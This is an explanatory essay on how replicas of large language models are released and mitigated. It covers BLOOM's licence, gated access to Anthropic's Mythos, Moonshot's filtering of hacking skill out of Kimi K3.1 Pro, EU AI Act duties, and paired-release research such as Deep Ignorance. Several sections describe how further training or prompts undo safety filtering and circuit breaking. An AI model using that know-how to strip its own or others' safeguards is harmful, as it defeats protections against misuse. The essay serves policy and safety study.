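In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM, which anyone could download for free if they accepted restrictions on its use. The model has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, but BigScience trained it on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, so it is more a rival to GPT-3 than a replica.

In its licence, the BigScience collaboration (2022) wrote that only a few companies and institutions could develop such models and that the models might endanger the public. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, describes thirteen forbidden kinds of use, including breaking the law, exploiting children, giving medical advice and publishing the model's text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, BigScience forbade uses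 for which the model was technically unfit or which raised ethical or legal concerns.

The licence also covers further-trained versions of BLOOM and new models trained on its output. Anyone who offers such a model to others must hold them to the same restrictions.

| Model | Who could get the weights | Commercial use | Can the developer end the licence at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, up to 66B | Anyone | Forbidden | Yes |
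| OPT-175B | Approved researchers | Forbidden | Yes |
| LLaMA, up to 65B | Approved researchers, until the leak | Forbidden | Yes |
| BLOOM, 176B | Anyone | Allowed, except for the forbidden uses | No |

BLOOM's terms target harmful uses better than Meta's do. The OPT licence forbids a small company from using the model to summarise its own documents, which does no harm. BLOOM's licence allows this but forbids medical chatbots. BigScience also gave all researchers access, so a critic could check a result on BLOOM without asking permission.

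BLOOM's licence reserves BigScience's right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but BigScience has no obvious way to do either on someone else's computer, and it does not know who its users are. As a result, BLOOM was hardly better protected against use by fraudsters than GPT-NeoX-20B.

BLOOM also weakened the case for Meta's decision to limit OPT-175B to researchers. Once anyone could download BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, withholding OPT-175B protected the public only to the extent that OPT-175B was more useful for causing harm than BLOOM.

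### Gated access in 2026

The most prominent gated models now come from a company that does not release its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable has filters, called classifiers, that screen for risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It passes those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the classifiers as a feature of Fable alone.

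The two models differ in the programs around them. Mythos resembles a faithful version reserved for people Anthropic trusts, and the other resembles a mitigated version. But if the two really share their weights, both have whatever refusals Anthropic trained into them, and Mythos is not an unmitigated model in the sense that OPT-175B was.

The arrangement exists because filters for the general public block legitimate work along with dangerous work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or an attack. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the public models "block most cyber work". Virologists and security testers with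 good intentions therefore need a separate way to get access.

That October, Anthropic began offering vetted security professionals three levels of access, and teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, released in November, through this programme or a similar one for the life sciences, and large business customers can also use it through a security product. Organisations doing general software or office work cannot get the model, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

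This kind of gated access avoids the main weakness of Meta's, because approved users don't receive the weights and so can't leak them. It resembles OpenAI's API for GPT-3, but with stricter vetting and more access for approved users.

This kind of access lacks most of what matters in a replica, though, because users can neither look inside the model nor keep a copy. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November. The programmes are also for people who want to use the model to secure software or study disease, so they offer little to someone who wants to study the model itself.

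In 2022, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of an unmitigated replica, but no developer seems to be doing this today. A group that wanted to could instead keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers run experiments there, including on the model's internals. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered something similar for LLaMA. This arrangement would reduce the risk of a leak while preserving fidelity, but the group would have to pay for the machines and supervise the researchers for as long as anyone might want to repeat an experiment. A company of Meta's size could afford that, but volunteers who trained their replica on donated computing probably could not.

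## The view that a replica should be made safer first, or withheld

Volunteers who cannot afford to host a replica for researchers can still withhold it. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did so in June 2019, about two months before the Brown students published OpenGPT-2. He had trained a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the size OpenAI was still withholding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) promised to publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

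### Leahy changes his mind

Google lent Leahy the processors through a research programme. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours on the project. He had already published a smaller replica, which was still slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2 that OpenAI had released by then, so the only question was whether to release the full-size model.

Alongside the technical post, Leahy wrote a long essay in favour of release and asked readers to argue with it. Many agreed with him. Jack Clark and two other OpenAI employees talked with him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated the matter more than its announcement suggested, but he still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, then persuaded him not to. Six days after the essay, Leahy announced that he would not release the model.

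Leahy's new argument was about models later than GPT-2. He stood by most of what he had written and had not decided that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to release. But he expected someone to eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be used to delaying a release when others raised safety concerns. Careers depend on publishing first, he argued, so if colleagues ridicule anyone who waits, people will compete by skipping precautions. Leahy therefore deferred to a worry he only partly shared. A norm of delaying has to apply to people in his position, because those who already think a release is dangerous don't need a norm to stop them.

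The replica turned out to be poor. OpenAI helped Leahy test it, and the table gives the results as perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 109 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 109 equally likely words.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
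| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

In the technical post, Leahy had said that his method differed only in minor ways from OpenAI's. He used a different procedure for adjusting the weights, collected newer web pages, favoured long texts and guessed the settings that OpenAI had not published. After the new measurements, he doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

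Withholding the replica therefore protected the public from very little. Leahy thought someone might have used the weights as a head start on a better model, but he agreed that his decision was mainly symbolic. It showed that a person who believed he had a powerful model would listen to objections and act on them, but not that withholding a model reduces harm, or that he would have withheld a replica as good as the original. Others did not follow the norm for long, since OpenGPT-2 appeared that August and worked about as well as GPT-2.

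The episode does support the modest precaution of measuring a model's abilities before releasing it. Leahy announced the release before he knew how good his model was. His own tests had mixed training data with test data, and his sample texts came from a half-trained version. If he had published at once, he would have released a model that nobody had properly tested.

Others had already defended OpenAI with the argument about norms. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, called GPT-2 a good "toy example" for working out rules before the stakes rose. Zelikman worried mostly about fake grassroots campaigns, in which a model writes thousands of varied comments in support of a cause. He expected someone to copy GPT-2 within months and conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from misusing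 it, could build their own. He still wanted OpenAI to withhold it, partly to give lawmakers a chance to respond, but would have let some non-profit institutions study it under contract.

A year later, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, which published its replicas because it thought research on them would do more good than harm. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that decided not to publish models by default, though it might make exceptions. EleutherAI carried on publishing, but Leahy explained that it had never had a policy of releasing everything, and that a default of secrecy would force Conjecture to think about the long-term effects of each piece of work before anyone outside saw it.

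### Why matching the original may not be a good enough reason

GPT-3's weights had no safety mitigations, but OpenAI supervised the customers who used the model. A builder who leaves out mitigations because the original had none is therefore considering only the weights. If someone publishes identical weights, people can use them without any of that supervision. Filtering the training data or training the replica to refuse would partly make up for this. In this respect, a replica with mitigations is closer to the original than one without them, because what a malicious user can get from it is closer to what a malicious customer could get from OpenAI.

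Another argument for caution is that a release cannot be undone, while a group that has withheld a replica for too long can still publish it. Researchers lose time during the delay and may miss the period in which the model resembles those in use. But that harm is usually limited, whereas the harm from mistakenly releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon has no such limit.

A shared norm would also help with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten groups can each build the same replica and that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each group independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

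1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

When any group can release a replica on its own, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Leahy reduced this risk by asking strangers to find flaws in his reasoning before he acted. Letting any single objection block a release would go too far, because a few nervous people could then stop useful ones. But a group that hears the same objection from several informed critics has good reason to doubt its own judgment.

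A chemist who repeats a published synthesis works under a fume hood even if the original paper doesn't mention one, and nobody calls the replication unfaithful. This analogy supports putting filters, contracts and supervision around a replica more clearly than it supports changing the replica's weights, because a fume hood doesn't alter the reaction, whereas filtering the training data alters the model.

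The case for mitigating first is weak for a new copy of GPT-3, since anyone who wants an unmitigated model of that strength can already download one. The case is much stronger for a replica of a current model, and for removing knowledge that hardly anyone studying language models needs, such as how to grow a pathogen.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had to choose between two builds of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it published both builds' results on a hacking test. The model is a further-trained version of Moonshot's own Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, rather than a replica. But Moonshot faced the same choice as the builders of a replica, whether to release the model that ordinary training had produced or a safer one.

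Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security holes during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between the initial training on general text and the final tuning. The other was security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

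It then compared the result with a build that kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The scores for the other two models come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

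| Model | Tasks solved | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes |

Moonshot put the filtered weights on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the new hacking ability apparently came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing the rest of that ability would probably require releasing a model that is worse at programming.

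In an announcement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it did not promise a harmless model. By its own count, the filtering was enough to move K3.1 Pro from about five points above DeepSeek's open model to about five points below it. Maier reports that Moonshot also placed the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

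An outside test makes the release look less cautious. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's higher score on Moonshot's test, although attacking a network, as in AISI's test, takes many more steps than exploiting a single known flaw, as in Moonshot's.

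Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations, so Moonshot could release a model less capable than the best closed models and still give everyone an ability that Anthropic had kept from most people. A developer who applies Moonshot's principle to a replica has to decide whether the "frontier" means what closed models can do or what the public can get them to do.

Moonshot may also have been thinking of regulators. A week earlier, according to AsiaOne, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find security holes.

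Some security specialists think this kind of filtering does harm. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can find and fix flaws before release. Saxe also expects attackers to strip the safety training from open models and train them further for hacking. If that is right, filtering weakens the model most for honest users, who would not bother to undo it. Moonshot argued in its announcement that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Filtering removed security skills that those organisations could have used. The argument depends on how hard a filter is to undo after release and how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find.

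### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone can test the filtered K3.1 Pro, as AISI did, but only Moonshot can test the unfiltered build. Outsiders therefore have to trust Moonshot's report of both the 90.5% figure and the 9.5-point drop, which is the only evidence that the filtering achieved anything.

The public weights of Kimi K3 are a poor substitute for the missing build. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro received substantially more compute in its later training, across hundreds of kinds of task. If it behaves differently from K3, the cause could be the filtering or any of that other training. K3.1 Pro is also far better at hacking than K3, so anyone who compared only the public models would conclude that the filtered one is more dangerous and learn nothing about the filter's effect.

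Outsiders also cannot measure the side effects of removing the security material. Moonshot kept its general programming tasks, but this removal may have made the model worse at writing secure code or at warning a programmer about a flaw. A fair test needs to compare builds trained with and without the material. Maier adds that the announcement contained no information about the training data, so nobody can train the missing build independently, and that the comparison with closed models used Moonshot's private test.

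Even so, Moonshot disclosed more than most developers do. Maier calls the comparison rare and suggests asking other companies for the same figures. Outsiders know roughly how little the filtering changed only because Moonshot disclosed the 90.5% figure.

### Conference rules

Researchers who build a replica usually want to publish a paper about it, and conferences set conditions for publication. Under the Code of Ethics of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors should include "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use" when they release models with a high risk of misuse. They should also supply enough information, which can include the data and the weights, for others to reproduce their results, and make their work accessible for outside scrutiny.

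NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist, with questions about reproducibility and about safeguards for risky models, and rejects any paper submitted without it. Anyone submitting a paper on an unmitigated replica therefore has to address both.

Builders can meet both rules without changing the weights. As an example of a safeguard, the NeurIPS code suggests requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get the model. Meta's terms for OPT-175B would probably have been enough. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language technology, also mentions gated release as a way to reduce risk. These rules support the view that builders should not simply publish a dangerous replica and leave the rest to users, but not the narrower claim that builders must filter the data or train the model to refuse.

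Conferences also have limited power. NeurIPS can reject or withdraw a paper, but it cannot recall released weights, and a group that announces its replica only in a blog post does not have to fill in the conference's form.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It allows the European Commission to fine providers from August 2026. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

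A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that rule, training GPT-NeoX-20B took about 5.7 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. Training a full copy of GPT-3 would take about 3.2 × 10²³, which is above it.

The Act relaxes some duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The relaxed rules do not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Commission can also place smaller models in that group.

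| Duty of the provider | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

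Training a new copy of GPT-3 would take about a thirtieth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. European law therefore does not require builders of replicas that size to add refusal training or safety filtering before publishing them, though they must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

The Act applies the same rules to replicas as to other models. The people who train the copy are its provider, whatever the developer of the original has already done to comply. Training a faithful copy of a leading model from 2026 would almost certainly take more than 10²⁵ operations, so its builders would have to assess and reduce systemic risks themselves, even if the original had no mitigations in its weights. The Act lets the provider choose the measures, but a filter on the developer's own servers would not restrict people who download the weights and run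 the model themselves.

The Act's research exemption matters more. It covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research on a model before it reaches the market. A group that trains a replica and studies it privately is therefore outside the law. Publishing the replica may change that, because the Act counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. A licence that permits commercial use, like EleutherAI's, also makes it hard to claim that research is the sole purpose. Volunteers could still argue that they supply nothing "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Act's definition requires, but relying on that would be risky for a powerful model.

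A research-only licence can add to a builder's duties. The Commission does not treat licences that forbid commercial use as open-source, so a replica released on Meta's terms for OPT would lose the relief from paperwork unless the research exemption fully covered it. A replica released on EleutherAI's permissive terms would keep that relief, although those terms do less to prevent misuse.

### If everyone mitigated first

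If every builder filtered its training data and released only the resulting model, outsiders would have no unfiltered model to compare it with. They could not measure what the filtering had changed, and most of the evidence about whether filtering works would come from companies with an interest in saying that it does.

Some discoveries would become harder to make. Moonshot learned that hacking ability grows out of ordinary training on code by observing a model it had not yet filtered. An outsider with only the filtered weights could see that the model is good at hacking, but not how much of that ability came from the security material. Old replicas such as GPT-NeoX-20B remain available but are far too weak to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel, so researchers cannot use them to study how such an ability develops.

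Supporters of mitigation can answer that someone outside the company needs the untreated model, but not everyone does. Moonshot could let AISI run the same test on both builds, which would check the 9.5 points without putting the more dangerous build on the internet. That would cost far less than serving hundreds of researchers. But everyone else would have to rely on one institute's report, and a government institute will choose questions that matter to a government. A linguist or a historian of the web who wanted to know what else the filtering had removed would probably not get access to the model.

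Withholding a replica also raises the question of when to release it, which Leahy's argument left open. A norm of respecting safety concerns gives a builder a reason to wait but no condition for release. OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 after nine months, when it had looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. Moonshot also had a rough standard, since it compared its model with closed ones that had been public for at least three months. If a builder withholds a replica without naming any such condition, the replica is as closed as the original, and critics have no way to argue that it is time to release it.

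## The view that both versions should be published together

If Moonshot had published its unfiltered build alongside the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone could have run a hacking test on both and measured the drop in score. Supporters of paired releases want outsiders to be able to make that comparison for any replica.

To make a pair, a group trains two models with the same design and settings on the same amount of text, in the same order as far as possible. The group changes only one thing, for example by removing documents about pathogens from one model's data. If the models then behave differently, that change is the likely cause.

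A pair also separates the effect of the mitigation from the effect of imperfect copying. On any test,

mitigated − original = (mitigated − faithful) + (faithful − original)

Suppose the original answers 70% of the questions correctly, the faithful version 68% and the mitigated version 60%. Imperfect copying then lowered the score by two points, and the mitigation lowered it by another eight. If the group published only the mitigated version, nobody could tell how much of the ten-point drop came from each. Imperfect copying alone can have large effects, as GPT-J's unusual skill at subtraction showed.

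### How Deep Ignorance works

Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford published the most thorough example in 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe 18 models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, built to test whether a model trained without text on a dangerous subject would still lack that knowledge after someone tampered with its weights. The suite does not copy a closed model, but its unfiltered version serves the same purpose as a faithful version because it shows what the same training produces without filtering.

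Some companies had already said that they filtered their training data for safety. But according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the project, none had described how it did this, how much data it removed or what effect the filtering had.

The filter has two stages. For the first, O'Brien and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3.3, to build a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", from about 15,000 scientific papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The second stage therefore sends flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples to recognise hazardous biology.

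Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text in the main stage of training, then 50 billion tokens of better text with more science in it. The researchers combined the two filter stages in several ways:

- The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything that the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage.
- The weak filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.
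- An extra-weak filter uses the classifier throughout, with a more lenient threshold, and removed 0.94% and 2.02%.

Filtering leaves less text to train on, so the filtered models could have performed worse just because they had less training than the unfiltered one. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text until every model had trained on 550 billion tokens. In the final stage of the weak filter, they also replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science text about the same. All settings apart from the data are identical, according to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's model card for the unfiltered version.

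Six of the 18 models completed both stages of training, with different combinations of filters or none. Four are snapshots from the end of the main stage. Another six are finished models with an extra safeguard, and two filtered models were then trained on deliberately false biology. EleutherAI also published snapshots of most models from throughout training, so researchers can see when the filtered and unfiltered versions began to diverge.

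### What the filter changed

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that hides the choices from the model and checks which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

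| Model | Biology questions, choices shown | Biology questions, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing with the choices hidden but scored about ten points above chance with them shown, perhaps because it had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The extra-weak filter achieved more than half of the strong filter's reduction on both versions of the test, although it removed only about a ninth as many documents in the main stage. EleutherAI could see this because it had published several strengths of filter, whereas a single pair of filtered and unfiltered models would have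 shown only that a filter worked.

General ability hardly changed, but the small differences are hard to interpret. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a test in which models guess the last word of a passage, where it scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%. There is no obvious reason why removing virology would help with that. The suite has only one model of each kind, so part of the gap may be luck in training. Training each version several times from different random weights would show how much of it is, but would multiply the cost.

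The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of papers from the collection the test questions were based on. All of them learned some of the missing biology, but after 10,000 training steps the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up, did much worse. It gave good scores at first, but further training soon undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia text.

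This resistance is limited, since 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the tokens used in each model's original training. At the same efficiency, processing them takes about nine processor-hours, or less than $20 at the rental price assumed earlier for GPT-NeoX-20B. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can train for that long can afford to train for longer. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

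Filtering also did little to stop the models from using hazardous information in their prompts. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of Anthropic's Claude, each based on a paper's abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find much of the information that was removed from its training data. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract, but no model withstood both further training and the abstract.

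All of this evidence comes from testing base models of one modest size on factual questions. Making a weapon takes much more than answering such questions, so the suite measures how well filtering removes knowledge, not how much it reduces the danger.

### Pythia: changing the data partway through

EleutherAI had published pairs before, though not to test safety filters. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one on the Pile and the other on a version without near-duplicate documents. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. The version without near-duplicates has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

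Other researchers had found that removing duplicates makes models better and reduces how much text they memorise word for word. Biderman and colleagues saw no clear benefit to general performance from removing them. The result might have differed with another dataset, since the Pile repeats some of its better sources on purpose.

They also made pairs in a way that took less computing. They restarted four models from snapshots saved shortly before the end of training and repeated the last 7% with the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%. The retrained models made fewer stereotyped guesses about which pronoun belonged to which occupation. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, the guesses switched from favouring stereotypes to going against them. The models became only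 slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Biderman and colleagues argued that comparing models trained on two different datasets could not have isolated the cause, because the datasets would differ in many ways. Even the order of the text may affect a model's biases. To repeat part of the training exactly, a group needs the weights, the data in its original order, and the internal state of the training program. A group that plans to publish both versions should therefore save all three from the start.

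### What the second version costs

One full training run for Deep Ignorance took about 15,600 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about five days on the project's 128 processors. At two dollars per processor-hour, a run would cost roughly $31,000. EleutherAI's contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000, far more than the published models would have cost at that price. Unpublished runs, a higher price or both presumably explain the difference.

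The filter needed less than 1% of the arithmetic of a training run, but it occupied 80 processors for a day and a half. That is about 2,900 processor-hours, nearly a fifth of the time that a full training run took. The arithmetic therefore greatly understates the cost to a group that rents processors by the hour, because the group pays even when they are mostly waiting for a text search to finish.

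A second training run is affordable for a small model, but its cost soon becomes the main obstacle for larger replicas. A second GPT-NeoX-20B would have added about $350,000 to EleutherAI's costs, and a second full-size copy of GPT-3 would add nearly $2 million.

Branching from a shared checkpoint, as in the pronoun experiment, costs much less. If the two versions share a fraction *s* of their training, the pair costs

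2 − *s*

times as much as one model. Two models that share the first 93% cost 1.07 times as much as one, so the second version of a $2 million replica would add only $140,000. EleutherAI saved money this way too. Its six finished models grew out of only four main runs, which required about 30% less training than six separate runs.

But a late branch cannot filter out material the model has already been trained on. At the end of the main stage, the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model scored 36.1% on the biology questions with hidden choices, almost exactly its score at the end of training. A filter introduced then would have been too late, unless the model later forgot the material. None of the 18 models had an unfiltered main stage and a filtered final one, so they don't show whether it would have. Results from Pythia give little reason to expect forgetting, since its models were about as likely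 to memorise a passage from early in training as one from late in training.

Late changes may work better for habits, such as using stereotypes or refusing requests, than for facts. Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They varied when they began adding sample refusals and harmful passages rewritten with warnings. The base models completed the fewest harmful prompts when the additions began after 20% or 60% of training. After further training on school mathematics, the models that had received the additions from the start or after 20% stayed safest.

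That seems to suggest that a pair could share at least the first fifth of its training. However, Sam and colleagues' models were trained only on text judged safe before the new material was added. A faithful version cannot share that beginning, because the data is already filtered. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with an unfiltered beginning to find out how late a pair can safely branch.

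Another approach gets both versions from a single training run. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer of a model for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. Setting the reserved weights to zero at the end produced a version with much less knowledge of biology.

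The method made training only 5% to 6% less efficient, and its effect was as hard to undo as that of strict filtering. The model trained this way and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of further training to recover their knowledge of biology, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned it after training. However, the largest model had just 254 million parameters, and the researchers removed knowledge of ordinary biology found on Wikipedia rather than knowledge of weapons.

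*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished model, so its method suits a group that has already trained its replica. The method works on models built from many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. It adds new experts and trains the model until hazardous text goes mainly through them and the old experts lose much of their knowledge of it. A developer can then give trusted users the full model and publish a copy without the new experts. On Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the score on a test of general knowledge by less than three.

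Jin and colleagues also report that the public version regains little of the hazardous knowledge during further training. But they kept the removable experts attached during that training and removed them afterwards. A developer can finish training its own model this way, but someone who downloads only the public version doesn't have those experts.

| How to make the second version | Extra training cost | Largest model tested | Main drawback |
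|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from the start (Deep Ignorance) | About 100% | 6.9 billion parameters | Price |
| Repeat the last part of training (Pythia) | 7% to 21% | 6.9 billion | The model keeps what it learned earlier |
| Reserve a removable part (Shilov and colleagues) | 5% to 6% | 0.25 billion | The full version also trains in an unusual way |

The last drawback matters more for a replica than for other models. If OpenAI trained GPT-3 in the ordinary way, a copy with a section reserved for biology differs from the original even before anyone removes that section. Jin and colleagues' method has a similar problem, because it also changes the old experts. A group could publish its weights from before the procedure as the faithful version, but then the two versions would differ in all the extra training as well as in the missing knowledge. A second full training run costs the most, but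 it leaves the faithful version exactly as it would have been without the mitigation.

### Re-LAION-5B and material that nobody may keep

Sometimes a group cannot publish the faithful version. LAION, a non-profit, compiled LAION-5B so that researchers could openly reproduce work on models that connect images and text. The dataset, which the makers of Stable Diffusion used, contained links to about 5.8 billion web images, with captions. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset down.

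LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset, in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that two child-protection organisations supplied more than 16 million hashes, short codes that identify a known image or link without showing it. LAION compared these with hashes it had already calculated for its dataset, so nobody at LAION had to open a suspicious link. Together with data from the Stanford researcher, the hashes matched 2,236 links, many of which were probably dead by then.

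LAION released the result in two versions:

- Re-LAION-5B research also leaves out entries with suspicious keywords and an automatic "unsafe" score above 0.95, which removed 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original.
- Re-LAION-5B research-safe lowers the threshold to 0.45 to remove most other explicit images, and leaves out 176 million entries, or 3%.

The research-safe version is a strict subset of the research version, so someone could train a model on each to study what explicit images contribute. Neither version is identical to the original dataset, LAION-5B, because both omit links to suspected images of child abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, even when the purpose is exact replication, so anyone who retrains an image generator that learned from LAION-5B has to accept a less faithful replica.

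LAION removed more of the original than the illegal links alone required, about 29,000 entries for every suspicious one. Because it removed so many, people with old copies can compare them with the new list and delete everything missing from it without learning which of the millions of deleted links were illegal. A list of only the 2,236 matches would have shown people where to find the illegal material.

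EleutherAI took a similar precaution with a less dangerous subject. It published the complete unfiltered training data for Deep Ignorance but not a separate collection of the documents its filter removed. Those documents are still in the public data, but anyone who wants them has to find them among about 500 million others.

### If the faithful version is a click away

A mitigated model does not stop a determined attacker if the faithful version is also public. Someone who had only the filtered Deep Ignorance model would have to gather hundreds of millions of tokens of good biology text and train on them, but if both versions are online, they can download the unfiltered model instead. Publishing both therefore carries all the risk of publishing the faithful version alone, and a group unwilling to take that risk should not publish both.

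Supporters can answer that most people who run a model are not attackers and use whichever version its developer recommends. If a company builds a homework helper on the mitigated version, its users are less likely to see abuse or dangerous advice they didn't ask for. LAION follows this principle and now derives all its smaller datasets from the research-safe version.

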